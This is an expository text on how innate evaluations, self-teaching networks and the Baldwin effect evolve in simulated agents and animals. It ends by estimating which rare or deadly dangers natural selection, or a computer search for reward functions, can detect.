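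Once agents do the right thing from birth, their evaluation networks matter less, and shielding can follow. A mutation that spoils an evaluation weight does little damage while the inherited actions are good, so selection removes it slowly and more such mutations can build up.

The same could happen with a danger. Suppose every agent is born running from carnivores, and a mutation changes the evaluation weight for carnivores from −3 to +3. A newborn with the mutation still runs, and if it meets few carnivores it may run all its life. But each time it gets away, its evaluation falls, and the learning rule makes running a little less likely. An agent that lives long enough, or meets enough carnivores, could unlearn the behaviour that protected it. By then the mutation may have spread through the whole population.

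Newborns in this population appear well protected because their starting policy correctly avoids danger. Their reward function is wrong about danger, but the fault shows only after learning has had time to change their behaviour. Singh and colleagues avoided this problem by starting every agent's predictions close to zero, so that no inherited behaviour could mask a bad reward function.

Ackley and Littman's evidence is the history of a single population, so it cannot show how often shielding leads to extinction. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's rebuilt simulation did not test this either. They note that the original effects appeared over more than three million steps, at least 1,500 times the length of their own runs.

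### Why at least one evaluation has to be innate

James Mark Baldwin, the psychologist after whom the Baldwin effect is named, took it as a fact of physiology that animals repeat what is good for them and stop what is harmful. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, object that this assumes what most needs explaining. Animals had to evolve a tendency to feel pleasure in conditions that help them reproduce and pain in conditions that harm them.

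An animal cannot learn to judge good and bad from scratch. To improve its behaviour, it needs a way to tell better from worse. It might have learned this too, but only by using an earlier evaluation. That chain has to start somewhere, so at least one evaluation must be innate.

Secondary rewards fit this argument because every chain of them starts from a primary reward. The argument does not show that the innate evaluation must be detailed or correct. A rat could inherit only a dislike of pain and learn the rest from that, as long as its first mistakes were painful but not fatal.

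Batali and Grundy thought Ackley and Littman had made it too easy for such an evaluation to evolve. Ackley and Littman's evaluation networks received the agent's health and energy as inputs, and those two quantities determined which agents died and which reproduced. A positive weight on each would be enough for a fairly good evaluation. Batali and Grundy wanted to see what would evolve without such inputs.

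### Three worlds with sixteen states

Each simulated world has sixteen states and four actions, with no food or predators. An agent senses its state only as a four-digit binary number. One rule, called the physics, determines the state that each action leads to. Another gives every state a fitness of −1, 0 or +1. The agents never find out these fitness values.

- In count-flip, each action flips one of the four digits. States with two 1s are good, and states with three or four are bad.
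- In mod-inc, an action adds 0, 1, 2 or 3 to the number of the state, starting again from 0 after 15. Fitness depends on the remainder when the number is divided by 3.
- In small-world, every action moves the agent one, two or three places round a ring, but which action gives which jump depends on where it is. States 0, 4, 8 and 12 are good, and the state just after each of them is bad.

Batali and Grundy used three measures of how hard each world was. Fitness difficulty is high when states with similar binary numbers differ in fitness. Physics difficulty is high when different actions from the same state lead to dissimilar states. Action difficulty measures how much the choice of action matters, based on how widely fitness varies among the states within reach.

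The main learning agents had two networks, much like Ackley and Littman's. The action network chose an action, and the evaluation network then scored the resulting state. A score above 0.5 counted as approval of the action, and anything lower counted as disapproval. Agents learned ten times faster from approval than from disapproval. For comparison, other agents had an inherited action network that never changed.

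Each population had 60 agents, and fitter agents were more likely to become parents. In each round, an agent faced all sixteen states once. Non-learners needed only one round because their behavior never changed, while learners had 100 or 500. The last three columns of the table give average fitness after 200 generations, over ten runs per condition.

| World | Fitness difficulty | Physics difficulty | Action difficulty | No learning | 100 rounds of learning | 500 rounds of learning |
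|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count-flip | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.685 | 0.598 | 0.627 |
| Mod-inc | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.447 | 0.461 | 0.499 |
| Small-world | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.441 | 0.576 | 0.632 |

(The scores are best compared within a world. They seem to have been rescaled, because by the stated rules even a perfect agent could not average more than 0.5 in count-flip.)

Learning clearly helped only in small-world. Batali and Grundy argue that it did so by splitting a hard problem into two easier ones. A sense of which states were good could evolve because the fitness rule was simple, and individuals could learn how to reach those states because the physics was fairly simple too. Evolving the right action for every state directly meant solving both problems at once. In mod-inc, the two separate problems were also hard, so splitting them helped little, and in count-flip, good actions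 were comparatively easy to evolve directly.

The mistakes an agent made before it had learned anything also lowered its average, which may be why 500 rounds gave better results than 100 in all three worlds.

Batali and Grundy also tested two other kinds of agent. The first kind learned to predict what their evaluation network would output after each possible action, and then tended to choose the action with the highest prediction. Learning did not significantly improve their scores in any world. With 500 rounds, it made them worse in mod-inc and in count-flip, where they scored 0.616 with learning and 0.771 without. The second kind learned a model of the physics and used the evaluation network to compare the states it predicted. They gained from learning only in small-world with 500 rounds, where their score rose from 0.383 to 0.545. The value of an inherited evaluation thus depends on how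 the agent learns as well as on the world. Batali and Grundy call their generalisations provisional because they tried only three worlds.

### Evaluations that are wrong in useful ways

Batali and Grundy measured the correlation between the evolved evaluations and true fitness, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. With the main design and 100 rounds of learning, the correlation levelled off near 0.25 in count-flip, reached 0.4 late in the mod-inc runs, and rose to just over 0.7 in small-world. Five times as much learning did not raise these correlations.

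Some of the disagreement between the evolved evaluations and true fitness was useful. The evaluation network of one agent from generation 200 in small-world gave outputs near 1 for all four good states and low outputs for all four bad ones. It also gave high outputs for states 2, 10 and 14, whose true fitness is zero. No action in state 12 leads directly to a good state. Two of the four actions lead to state 13, which is bad, one leads to 14 and one to 15. Because the evaluation network overvalues state 14, the agent learns to go there and avoids 13.

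The error seems to help because the learning rule can strongly reinforce an action only when the output is above 0.5. An accurate evaluation would not rate any action available in state 12 as good, and the agent would learn only slowly from bad ratings. Rating a harmless state as good gives the agent an action to reinforce strongly. This is a small example of Singh and colleagues' finding that the best reward may differ from fitness, with rewards that nobody had specified in advance.

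At birth, the same agent's most likely action led to a bad state from four of the sixteen states. After 100 rounds of learning, none of its most likely actions did. The total fitness of the states it would most likely reach from all sixteen rose from 1 to 10, out of a possible 12.

But an agent that enters a bad state in these worlds loses one point and carries on. If the bad states had been deadly, this agent would most likely have died in its first round, before its evaluation network had trained it to do anything else. The experiment shows that selection can produce a usable evaluation of harm that every agent meets constantly and survives, but it does not cover harm that is rare or fatal.

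An agent that learns a model of the physics seems better suited to dealing with deadly states, because it evaluates the predicted result of an action before taking it. In principle, it could avoid a state it had never entered. But although the evolved models were trained by experience directly on the true physics, they became slightly less accurate over the generations while the agents' fitness rose.

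In one such agent, the first binary digit of the predicted state was always 1, so the model treated states 0 to 7 as if they were states 8 to 15. This does no harm in small-world, because states eight places apart have the same fitness. The model also made stranger errors. In state 0, it predicted state 10 for one action and state 9 for the other three, and all four predictions were wrong. The evaluation network valued state 10 slightly more than state 9, so the agent chose the action for which the model predicted state 10. That action took it to the harmless state 2 and away from state 1, which is bad.

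Batali and Grundy trace this to the first generations, when evaluations were close to random and an accurate model was no advantage. The agents that did best were those whose two networks happened to make errors that fitted together. Later evaluation networks evolved to work with models that were already distorted, so selection did not favor accuracy in them.

Nobody could therefore infer this agent's likes and dislikes from its evaluation network alone. The network gives state 12 its highest value, but that value has no effect because the model never predicts state 12. Selection cannot improve an evaluation that never influences what an agent does. Shielding has the same cause, though in that case inherited actions make the evaluation irrelevant.

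### Newborns with evaluations but no inherited actions

Batali and Grundy tested how much of the improvement came from learning and how much from better behaviour at birth. They gave every newborn random weights in the network that learning trains, so the evaluation networks could still evolve, but no agent could inherit good behaviour.

Agents of the main design did significantly worse under these conditions, even though their evaluations came to match true fitness about as well as before. A good evaluation was therefore not enough by itself, at least when agents had 100 rounds to learn. The agents that learned to predict their own evaluations lost even more fitness, but their evaluation networks became more accurate than when agents could also inherit good behaviour.

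This last result comes from repeated runs and fits the idea of shielding. Evaluations stay poor when agents can rely on inherited behaviour, and selection improves them when that behaviour is removed. An accurate innate aversion to danger may therefore evolve under conditions in which newborns behave badly, and if a first mistake is fatal, these newborns die before they can use the aversion.

In the ordinary small-world runs, agents inherited both. Learning did not help the first generation, whose evaluations were random, but by generation 20 it improved performance in all three designs. By generation 400, newborns that predicted their own evaluations did better than their ancestors from generation 20 did after 100 rounds of learning. Batali and Grundy take this as an example of the Baldwin effect.

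Inherited behaviour could also hinder learning. In one agent of this kind, the predictions for all four actions in states 8 and 9 were zero at birth and still zero after training. The agent therefore kept choosing at random there and sometimes stepped from state 8 into state 9, a bad state, even though its evaluation network correctly gave state 9 a low value.

### How accurate does an inner signal need to be?

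Peter Todd and Geoffrey Miller studied the question with even simpler creatures in 1991. According to Batali and Grundy, each creature had a network of only three nodes and received several sensory signals. The population evolved to detect features of the environment that correlated with fitness. The creatures both learned and evolved, on a task closely matched to their architecture.

Batali and Grundy also mention a U-shaped relationship between the accuracy of the creatures' internal reinforcement and how much the creatures used it, so use did not simply rise with accuracy. One likely reason is that accuracy has two opposite effects. A more accurate signal is better to learn from, but a very accurate one may be good enough to act on directly, which leaves less to learn. For example, if foxes always smell of fox, a rat does best to run as soon as it smells one.

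### Networks that teach themselves

An individual's senses constantly supply information, but as *Learning and evolution* points out, this information gives very little direct indication of how well the individual's life is going. Evolution might produce a way of converting it into a reward, as in Ackley and Littman's agents, or into a more specific instruction about what to do.

In 1993, Stefano Nolfi and Domenico Parisi tried evolving networks that teach themselves how to move. Robinson and Bullinaria describe the design in *Neuroevolution of Auto-Teaching Architectures*. The same sensory inputs feed two sets of outputs. The first set controls the agent's movements through weights that change during life. The second set uses fixed inherited weights to supply a target for each movement output, and after every step, learning moves the first set closer to these targets. The teaching outputs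 thus specify the move the agent should have made, whereas an evaluation network can only mark a move as better or worse.

Nolfi and Parisi simulated agents that searched for food on a grid, sensing the direction and distance of the nearest item. They reported that self-teaching agents did better than agents whose evolved weights stayed fixed for life. But in the same year, Williams and Bounds analysed a similar task and found that simpler networks without self-teaching did better than more complex networks with it.

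An inherited teacher may also add little, because weights that can specify the right move as a target could usually have produced that move directly. Robinson and Bullinaria expect a good fixed policy to remain good for life in an unchanging world, with no need for a teacher. Nolfi and Parisi later made the task harder by placing each simulated robot at random in one of two environments that required different ways of searching. Self-teaching robots beat fixed ones because they could adapt to their environment, while fixed robots had to use a compromise.

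In Robinson and Bullinaria's own experiment, winter can kill the agents. They live on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, and a year lasts 600 days. Food is plentiful in summer, but none appears in winter. An agent uses one unit of energy a day and can hold only 100, so it starves in winter unless it has buried food to eat later. Its fitness is the number of days it survives.

In the first version, agents could sense the time of year and their own energy. Fixed and self-teaching agents did equally well over twenty evolutionary runs. The best agents buried food in summer and ate only when winter was close or their energy was low. No newborn had lived through a winter, but evolution had connected the season directly to the right action, so a teaching signal could add nothing.

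Robinson and Bullinaria then removed both senses, leaving only the position of the nearest food. A fixed agent standing on food now received the same input whatever the date, so it had to do the same thing every time. The fixed agents evolved to eat all the food they found and died after about 410 days. Self-teaching agents started life burying food and later switched to eating it, which kept them alive for about 450 days. Their changing weights acted as a rough clock, though most still died in their first winter.

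Once each weight could evolve its own learning rate, many agents survived for several years, and some regularly reached the experiment's limit of 5,000 days. They buried food only in summer, but the mechanism behind this differed between evolutionary runs, and Robinson and Bullinaria could not fully explain it.

These agents prepared for a deadly winter before experiencing one, without sensing any sign that it was coming. They could do this because winter had come on the same days in every ancestor's life. The experiment did not include an early winter, and an agent that sensed neither the season nor its own energy would have had little warning of one.

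## Does the Baldwin effect turn learned avoidance into innate avoidance?

Floreano and Urzelai report in *Evolution and Learning in Autonomous Robotic Agents* that agents in Ackley and Littman's long-lived population had to learn to approach plants for roughly the first 600 generations, but later newborns did so without learning. Batali and Grundy's agents shifted similarly from learned to innate skill. Avoidance might follow the same course. Rats would at first learn to avoid foxes, their descendants would need less learning, and eventually rats would avoid foxes from birth.

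The Baldwin effect seems able to turn learned avoidance into innate avoidance for some dangers. But it depends on animals surviving their mistakes and learning from them, so it works poorly for dangers that kill at first contact.

### Baldwin's proposal

Some inherited traits look as if an ancestor must have acquired them during its lifetime. The classic example is the ostrich foetus, which has calluses on its rump before it has ever sat down (Mayley, 1996, *No Pain, No Gain*). Followers of Jean-Baptiste Lamarck explained such cases by supposing that parents pass on changes to their own bodies. In 1896 Baldwin proposed an explanation that needed only natural selection. Conwy Lloyd Morgan and Henry Fairfield Osborn published much the same idea that year.

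Suppose foxes move into a field whose rats have no inherited response to them. The rats differ in how quickly they learn from a bite. Quick learners survive and breed more often, so the population persists, but every generation has to learn to avoid foxes. A few rats are born, by chance, slightly wary of the smell. They need fewer bites to learn to avoid foxes, and if bites are harmful, they leave more offspring. After many generations, newborns avoid foxes with little or no learning. The biologist Conrad Waddington later called this last step genetic assimilation.

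The result looks Lamarckian. Turney, in *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect*, explains the difference using a short-necked animal that stretches to reach high leaves. On Lamarck's view, its offspring inherit slightly longer necks because it stretched, whereas on Baldwin's they inherit only the ability to stretch, which keeps the lineage alive long enough for longer necks to arise by ordinary variation and spread.

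Lamarck's mechanism would also need to work backwards from a changed body to the genes that would have built it. Turney had this problem with his own software, which evolved settings for a program that builds decision trees from data. The program easily produced a tree from the settings and the data, but nobody knew an algorithm for recovering the settings from a finished tree. The problem is much larger for a rat's learned fear of foxes, which consists of altered connections in the brain, because genes don't specify the brain connection by connection.

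### A needle in a haystack

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, tested the idea on a problem chosen to be extremely hard for evolution. Their simulated animals have 20 possible brain connections, and only one arrangement of them is useful. An animal with 19 correct connections does no better than one with none. A graph of fitness across all possible genomes would be flat except for a single spike, so selection has no gradual improvements to favor.

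Each connection has its own gene, which comes in three forms. A 1 fixes the connection correctly for life, a 0 fixes it wrongly for life, and a ? leaves it to learning. The animal learns by setting all its ? connections at random on every trial, and it stops if the whole arrangement is right. Offspring inherit their parents' 1s, 0s and ?s, but none of the settings their parents found.

Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, lists the numbers. There are 1,000 animals, and each has up to 1,000 trials in its life. At the start a quarter of all genes are 1s, a quarter are 0s and half are ?s. An animal that succeeds on trial i has fitness

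F = 1 + 19 × (1000 − i) / 1000

An animal born with the right arrangement scores 20, one that finds it halfway through life scores 10.5, and one that never finds it scores 1.

If each gene is equally likely to be a 1 or a 0, a newborn has the right arrangement with a probability of 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. A population of 1,000 would produce such an animal about once in a thousand generations. If genes can also be ?s, about three newborns in a thousand carry no 0 and so have some chance of success. Most of these have too many ?s to try every possibility in 1,000 guesses. Even so, the probability that at least one animal in the first generation succeeds is a little over 40 per cent.

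Harvey calculated the expected fitness of an animal that has no 0s, depending on how many of its genes are ?s:

| Learnable genes (all others correct) | Expected fitness |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20.00 |
| 1 | 19.96 |
| 5 | 19.39 |
| 8 | 15.23 |
| 9 | 11.65 |
| 10 | 7.87 |
| 12 | 3.14 |
| 14 | 1.57 |
| 20 | 1.01 |

With learning, selection can reward a genome that is only partly right, which it could not do before. An animal with ten ?s has 1,024 possible arrangements to try and finds the right one in about 62 per cent of lives. If its offspring has a 1 in place of one of those ?s, only 512 arrangements remain and expected fitness rises by almost half.

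Houghton (2024) recounts in *Cooperation as well as learning* that the 0s in the simulation disappeared within about 20 generations. The 1s became more common but did not replace all the ?s, which still made up about 45 per cent of the genes. That share then seemed to remain stable.

### Was the learning necessary?

Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution without learning never solved the problem. They argued that even if a perfect genome arose by chance, mating would break it apart, leaving fewer than one perfect descendant on average. Many readers concluded that some adaptations could hardly have evolved without learning.

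Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, found that this was wrong. When they ran the same kind of simulation with no learners, the perfect genome took over in 14 of 100 runs within 150 generations. The argument about mating is also wrong. When a perfect animal mates with a random one, only about one offspring in 19 is perfect, but a perfect animal has 20 times the fitness of the others, so it can expect slightly more than one perfect descendant.

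Larger populations of non-learners did better still. Success was nearly certain with about 10,000 animals, and with 100,000 it took 28 generations on average, about as fast as Hinton and Nowlan's 1,000 learners with 1,000 guesses each. In this model, learning makes up for a small population.

Santos and colleagues also point out that Hinton and Nowlan's settings give each animal almost as many tries as there are combinations. An average genome starts with ten ?s, which makes 1,024 combinations, and each animal gets 1,000 tries. With 30 genes and the same number of tries, learners would need more than a thousand generations.

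There is little evidence from real animals. In Waddington's experiments, acquired traits became innate in fruit flies, but Mayley cites John Maynard Smith's objection that the traits were not useful responses to the conditions that produced them. A flexible breeding season helped dark-eyed juncos settle in coastal California, but nobody showed that the new season had become genetically fixed. As of 2014, Santos and colleagues saw no clear empirical case of the complete Baldwin effect. The simulations show that the effect can happen, but they are much less informative about how often it does.

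### Why good learners can stay learners

For assimilation to occur, learning has to cost something. Mayley puts this in a short formula. If J is a useful behaviour, an animal that is born with some other behaviour and learns J has fitness

F = f(J) − C

where f(J) is the fitness of an animal born with J, and C is the total cost of learning it. An animal born closer to J pays a smaller C and leaves more offspring. If C is zero, being born with J brings no advantage, however useful J is.

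When every animal quickly learns the right behaviour, those with good and bad genes behave alike, so selection cannot favour the good genes. Modellers call this the hiding effect. In Harvey's figures, replacing the last ? with a 1 raises expected fitness from 19.96 to 20, or 0.2 per cent. Shielding in Ackley and Littman's population is similar, except that the innate actions hid faults in the evaluation network.

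With so little pressure, chance decides what happens to the last few genes. Harvey traced the descendants of the first successful animal in his own version of the simulation. Within ten generations or so, at least half of the whole gene pool typically came from that one animal, including whichever ?s it happened to carry. Random fluctuation then did the rest. After 500 generations, between 6 and 20 per cent of genes were still ?s, and in 19 of 20 runs at least one gene had become a ? in every animal. (Harvey could not explain why Hinton and Nowlan's share had been so much higher, and he wondered whether their hand-drawn graph was only meant loosely.)

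A rat species might therefore never evolve a fully innate fear of foxes if young rats could easily learn the part that wasn't innate, for example from one harmless fright. This would matter little as long as such frights stayed harmless.

Turney thinks computer scientists have paid too much attention to the benefits of learning and too little to its drawbacks. He lists ten trade-offs between learning and instinct, several of which bear directly on danger. Learning takes time, and an animal is easier to kill before it has learned to defend itself. Learning also depends on the right experience, which an unlucky animal may not get, and it uses energy. But instinct is brittle, and a strong inborn bias that points the wrong way takes more experience to correct than a weak one. Instinct therefore does best where the world changes slowly compared with the length of a generation. Turney gives avoiding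 snakes as an example of a behaviour better left to instinct.

Mayley classifies the disadvantages of learning slightly differently. Learning uses energy, wastes time before the animal gets the behaviour right, and can harm the animal when it gets the behaviour wrong, for example if it eats a bad berry or falls off a precipice. Hinton and Nowlan's fitness formula includes only the wasted time, because wrong guesses in their model do no harm.

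In artificial systems, the fitness penalty for learning also depends on when the agent is scored. Some outer searches score an agent throughout its life, so early mistakes lower its fitness. Others score it only after training, and Mayley notes that the penalty then disappears. If an engineer restarts an agent after every fatal mistake and selects only on final performance, the search does not favor an agent that was born cautious over one that learned caution from those mistakes.

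### Near in behaviour, far apart in the genes

Even when learning has large drawbacks, selection can make a learned behaviour innate only if genetic changes can produce the innate version. Mayley's condition is that behaviours close enough for an animal to learn one from the other should also have genomes that are close together. He calls this neighbourhood correlation, and he built an artificial genetic code that violates it.

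In a four-digit version of that code, an animal's behaviour matches its genome if the genome has an even number of 1s, and has every digit flipped if the number is odd. The genome 1000 produces the behaviour 0111, so learning needs to change only one digit to reach the best behaviour, 1111. But the only genome that produces 1111 is 1111 itself, which is three mutations away from 1000. An offspring with the first of these mutations, to 1100, behaves as 1100 and is further from the best behaviour than its parent was. Animals with this code could keep learning the best behaviour forever without any being born with it.

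Real genomes are probably less extreme, but they don't specify single connections, so a learned change in one connection has no exact counterpart in the genome. Downing (2010), in *The Baldwin Effect in Developing Neural Networks*, suggests two looser counterparts. Genes could increase the number of links between two brain regions, making it easier to strengthen the right one later. Or they could shift growth and tuning from adult life into early development, where the genome has more control. Either way, a coarse version of what ancestors learned becomes innate. The rat, for example, might inherit a brain that readily connects smells to fear and learn the details from experience.

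Floreano and Urzelai describe an experiment by Nolfi, Parisi and Jeffrey Elman in which simulated animals searched for food while learning to predict what they would sense after each move. Selection depended only on how much food they ate. After many generations, the animals predicted no better at birth than the random first generation had, but they learned to predict better than that generation did, so evolution had given them a predisposition to learn the skill without the skill itself.

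Such a predisposition would help a lot against painful dangers, since a rat that becomes afraid after one bite is much safer than one that needs ten. It would not help a rat whose first bite is fatal.

### Networks that learn to tell food from toxin

*The rise and fall of learning* (Watson and Wiles, 2002) followed the whole process in evolving neural networks. Each network received a pattern representing either food or toxin, and it "ate" the item if its output passed a threshold. Eating food added a point to its score and eating toxin took one away. The genome held the network's starting weights and its learning rate, so the amount of learning could evolve too. Large learning rates made the network overcorrect and swing from one wrong response to another.

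The learning rate first rose steeply, as selection favoured networks that could learn the task at all. At around generation 100, nearly the whole population could do it. The learning rate then fell because the networks were inheriting the right response, and behaviour stayed just as good. Learning never disappeared completely, which Watson and Wiles attribute to mutation and changing toxin patterns.

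They contrast their result with that of Robert French and Adam Messinger, whose simulated agents could also evolve how much they learned. In that simulation, learning carried no penalty, and genetic progress stopped once the agents could learn the correct behaviour.

While learning rates were high, the networks' innate response to food became worse than random weights would produce, probably because small starting weights left a fast learner more room to adjust. A population that copes well by learning may thus, for a time, produce newborns that are less prepared than their ancestors. When the danger is mild, this only means that newborns take longer to learn at first.

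These networks inherited mostly a response to food. The food pattern stayed the same in every generation, but the toxin pattern changed at random from day to day, so no toxin lasted long enough for the networks to evolve an aversion to it. They still rarely ate toxin, but they had help that a rat does not get. After every item, the learning rule moved the output towards the correct answer, and a network that had eaten toxin lost a point and went on to the next day.

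### When a wrong guess kills

Watson and Wiles's networks survive every toxin they eat, and Hinton and Nowlan's animals survive every wrong guess. To see what difference deadly mistakes would make, suppose each wrong guess in Hinton and Nowlan's model kills the animal with probability d, and everything else stays the same.

When mistakes were harmless, an animal with ten learnable genes and all others correct found the right arrangement in 62 per cent of lives. The table shows how that chance falls as mistakes become more dangerous. The last column gives the increase in an animal's chance of survival if its one remaining learnable gene becomes innate.

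| Chance that a wrong guess kills (d) | Success with ten learnable genes | Gain in survival from making the last gene innate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | none |
| 0.1% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 9% | 1% |
| 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 100% |

When every mistake is fatal, an animal gets only one guess, so a ? is no better than a coin toss between 1 and 0. In a population with the original mix of genes, a newborn has a one in 2²⁰ chance of having the right arrangement, the same as an animal that cannot learn. Most of the slope that learning added around the fitness spike therefore disappears.

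The last column shows the opposite trend. There is almost no selection for making the final gene innate when mistakes are harmless, and selection is strongest when they are always fatal, because an animal born with the right setting then survives twice as often as one that has to guess. However, learning barely helps evolution start towards innate avoidance of deadly dangers. Dangers that are painful but seldom fatal are the best candidates for the Baldwin effect, because enough animals survive to sustain the population and enough are injured for innate avoidance to be an advantage.

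How much danger learners can tolerate depends on how many mistakes they must make before they learn. The animals in the table have to make hundreds of guesses, so even a one per cent risk of death per mistake kills most of them. A rat that needs only one lesson can tolerate much more. If four out of five rats escape their first fox with a bite, those survivors can learn from it, which leaves plenty of learners for the Baldwin effect to operate. The effect can't operate if the first attack always kills, because no rat survives to learn.

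Those survivors also have to recognise the bite as bad. Hinton and Nowlan admit in a footnote that their animals must somehow know when they have found the right arrangement, and that this ability has to exist before the Baldwin effect can begin. Batali and Grundy's innate evaluation is the same requirement. The Baldwin effect could turn a learned link between fox smell and pain into an inborn dislike of the smell, but it could not have produced the pain itself.

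When a danger kills at once, selection has to act directly on inherited differences, such as a dislike of fox smell that a few rats happen to be born with. Santos and colleagues' results for non-learners suggest that this is more feasible than it once seemed if the population is large, even when 20 genes have to be right together.

An aversion may also be much easier to evolve than that. A rat that dislikes fox smell a little probably survives slightly more often than one that doesn't, and a rat that dislikes it more survives more often still. Hinton and Nowlan concede that the Baldwin effect is of little interest when fitness already rises gradually like this. It matters most when a useful response needs several parts that are worthless separately, such as recognising a complex pattern, freezing at the right distance and then fleeing in the right direction. If such a response guards against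 something that always kills, it has to evolve without help from individual learning.

Companions might supply some of that help. Houghton replaced learning with cooperation in a model much like Hinton and Nowlan's. His 1,024 animals each had 20 genes, all either 1 or 0. They met in random groups of four, and a group succeeded if, for each of the 20 genes, at least one member had a 1. At first only about one group in 256 succeeded, but that was enough for selection to work on. The average number of correct genes rose quickly to 16 and then slowly towards 20.

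Houghton did not model danger, and his scheme works only where animals can benefit from parts of an adaptation that their companions have and they lack. This might be true of alarm calls. If one rat in a group recognises the fox and its call sends the others running, they survive a danger they could neither have learned about nor recognised by themselves. But good companions, like good learning, can weaken selection for innate recognition. Once Houghton's animals had 16 correct genes each, a group of four succeeded 97 per cent of the time, which left little pressure to acquire the remaining four genes. A rat from such a group would have only its own genes to rely on if it met the fox alone.

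## Which dangers can selection detect?

Whether an inborn dislike of fox smell spreads through a rat population depends on how often the rats meet foxes, how many die, how well the dislike protects them, and how much food they lose by running from harmless smells. With a number for each, one can estimate which dangers are common enough for selection to produce an aversion to them.

### The advantage of one aversion

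Let p be the chance that a rat meets the danger at some time in its life, and d the chance that the meeting kills it. An ordinary rat then survives the danger with probability 1 − pd. If the aversion prevents a share e of those deaths, a wary rat survives with probability 1 − pd(1 − e). But the wary rat also abandons good food because of smells that mean nothing, and c is the share of its expected offspring that it loses through these false alarms. The advantage of the aversion, s, is the difference:

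s ≈ [1 − pd(1 − e) − c] − [1 − pd] = pde − c

If all these quantities are small, a wary rat leaves about 1 + s offspring for every one an ordinary rat leaves.

Suppose that one rat in a hundred meets the fox before breeding, the fox always kills, the aversion prevents nine deaths in ten, and false alarms reduce the number of offspring by 0.2 per cent. Then s = 0.01 × 1 × 0.9 − 0.002 = 0.007, so wary rats leave 1,007 offspring for every 1,000 that ordinary rats leave. This small difference compounds over generations. If one rat in a thousand has the aversion at the start, about half the rats will have it after 1,000 generations, and nearly all after 2,000.

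If a flood reaches a burrow in only one lifetime out of 100,000 and the other numbers stay the same, the aversion to the sound of rising water has a benefit of 0.000009 and a loss of 0.002, so s is about −0.002. The aversion would save nearly every rat that faced the flood, but selection removes it because its false alarms lose over two hundred times as many offspring as it saves. With these values of d, e and c, the benefit equals the loss when p is about 0.0022, or one lifetime in 450.

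The share e depends on the warning cue. If the rat cannot sense the danger until it is too late, e is zero and no aversion will evolve, however common the danger is. Deaths that the rat's own learning would have prevented do not count towards e. Other things being equal, e is therefore higher where a first mistake is usually fatal, as one would expect from Samuelson and Swinkels's suggestion about untestable dangers.

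An average value of p can mislead when a danger strikes a whole field at once. Suppose a flood comes every hundred generations and drowns half of the ordinary rats but only one in twenty of the wary ones. Between floods, false alarms reduce the ratio of wary to ordinary rats to 82 per cent of its starting value. The flood then nearly doubles the ratio, which leaves it at about 1.6 times its starting value. If the flood comes only once in a thousand generations, the ratio falls to 14 per cent of its starting value before the flood and rises to only 26 per cent after it. After a few such cycles, there may be no wary rats left.

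### When luck outweighs selection

Even an aversion that never caused a false alarm could fail to spread. The aversion to the rare flood would then have a positive s of 0.000009, but which rats breed also depends on luck. Biologists call the resulting random changes in gene frequency genetic drift.

In a field with 1,000 breeding rats, half of them wary, luck alone typically moves the wary share up or down by about 1.6 percentage points per generation, while an advantage of 0.007 raises it by less than 0.2. But selection pushes in the same direction every generation, while the effects of luck partly cancel, so after about 80 generations selection has usually had the larger effect. With half the advantage, this takes four times as long. Time is also limited, because luck will usually have eliminated one of the two types after roughly as many generations as there are breeding rats. Selection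 therefore has little effect on which type survives when the advantage is much smaller than 1/N, where N is the size of the breeding population. For selection to have much effect on the flood aversion without false alarms, N would have to be over 100,000.

Aversions well above this limit often disappear too, because each starts in a single animal. Under a standard approximation in population genetics, a new advantageous mutation has a chance of about 2s of eventually spreading through a large population. For the fox aversion that chance is 1.4 per cent, so the mutation would have to arise about 70 times, on average, before it spread.

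### The same problem in a simulation

An engineer who searches for reward functions by computer faces a similar limit. Suppose the search tests each candidate in M simulated lifetimes, and a reckless agent meets a catastrophe in each lifetime with probability p. The chance that the whole test passes without one is

(1 − p)^M

With p at 0.0001 and M at 1,000, a reward function with no aversion to the danger would have a perfect record in 90 per cent of tests. In those tests, it would also tend to score higher than a cautious one, because the cautious agent loses a little to false alarms in every lifetime.

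M has to be about 3/p, which is 30,000 lifetimes here, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one catastrophe. Testing all 3,240 candidates in Singh and colleagues' Hungry-Thirsty experiment that many times would take about 97 million lifetimes.

Choosing the best of many candidates makes selection more likely to miss a danger. If a search gives 30,000 lifetimes to each of a hundred equally reckless reward functions, about five will by luck never meet the catastrophe. Those five will have the best scores, so a search that keeps the top scorers will keep the candidates whose tests gave the least evidence about the danger.

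Unlike nature, engineers can make a danger much more common in the simulation than it is in the world, as experimenters do when they fill a small map with predators and pitfalls. The engineers can then weight the scores to allow for the danger's true frequency. But this helps only with dangers they have thought of, whereas natural selection doesn't depend on anyone thinking of the danger. It can also act over many lifetimes, since 1,000 wary rats in each of 1,000 generations add up to a million.

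### Why false alarms can be worth having

In the calculation for the fox, the aversion was a net benefit because c was small. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, explains why evolved defences such as anxiety, pain, coughing and vomiting so often occur when they aren't needed. People put up with a smoke detector's false alarms because they are a minor annoyance, whereas a missed fire could be a catastrophe.

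His rule for a single decision compares the cost of responding, CR, with the cost of failing to respond when the danger is real, CD. If the response gives complete protection, an animal should respond whenever the probability of danger, pD, satisfies

pD > CR / CD

Nesse's example is a noise that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories and a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, so running is the better choice whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 per cent. He concludes that 99 per cent of such flights will be false alarms and that these are nonetheless normal. That figure applies only to noises at the threshold. The overall proportion is lower because some noises are much more likely to come from a lion.

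The threshold rises if running prevents only a share e of the harm, because the right-hand side becomes CR / (e × CD). The threshold hardly changes if running saves nine animals in ten, but if it saved only one in a hundred, running would not be worth the effort even when the lion was certainly there.

Nesse's pD applies to a single noise and p to a whole life, so the two are related by the number of false alarms. If a rat runs from 200 harmless smells in its lifetime and each run reduces its offspring by 0.001 per cent, its c is 0.002, the figure used for the fox. A sharper nose would reduce the number of false alarms. Nesse points out that better information can do this without making an animal any less safe, so selection can improve an aversion by refining the cue that triggers it as well as by changing its strength.

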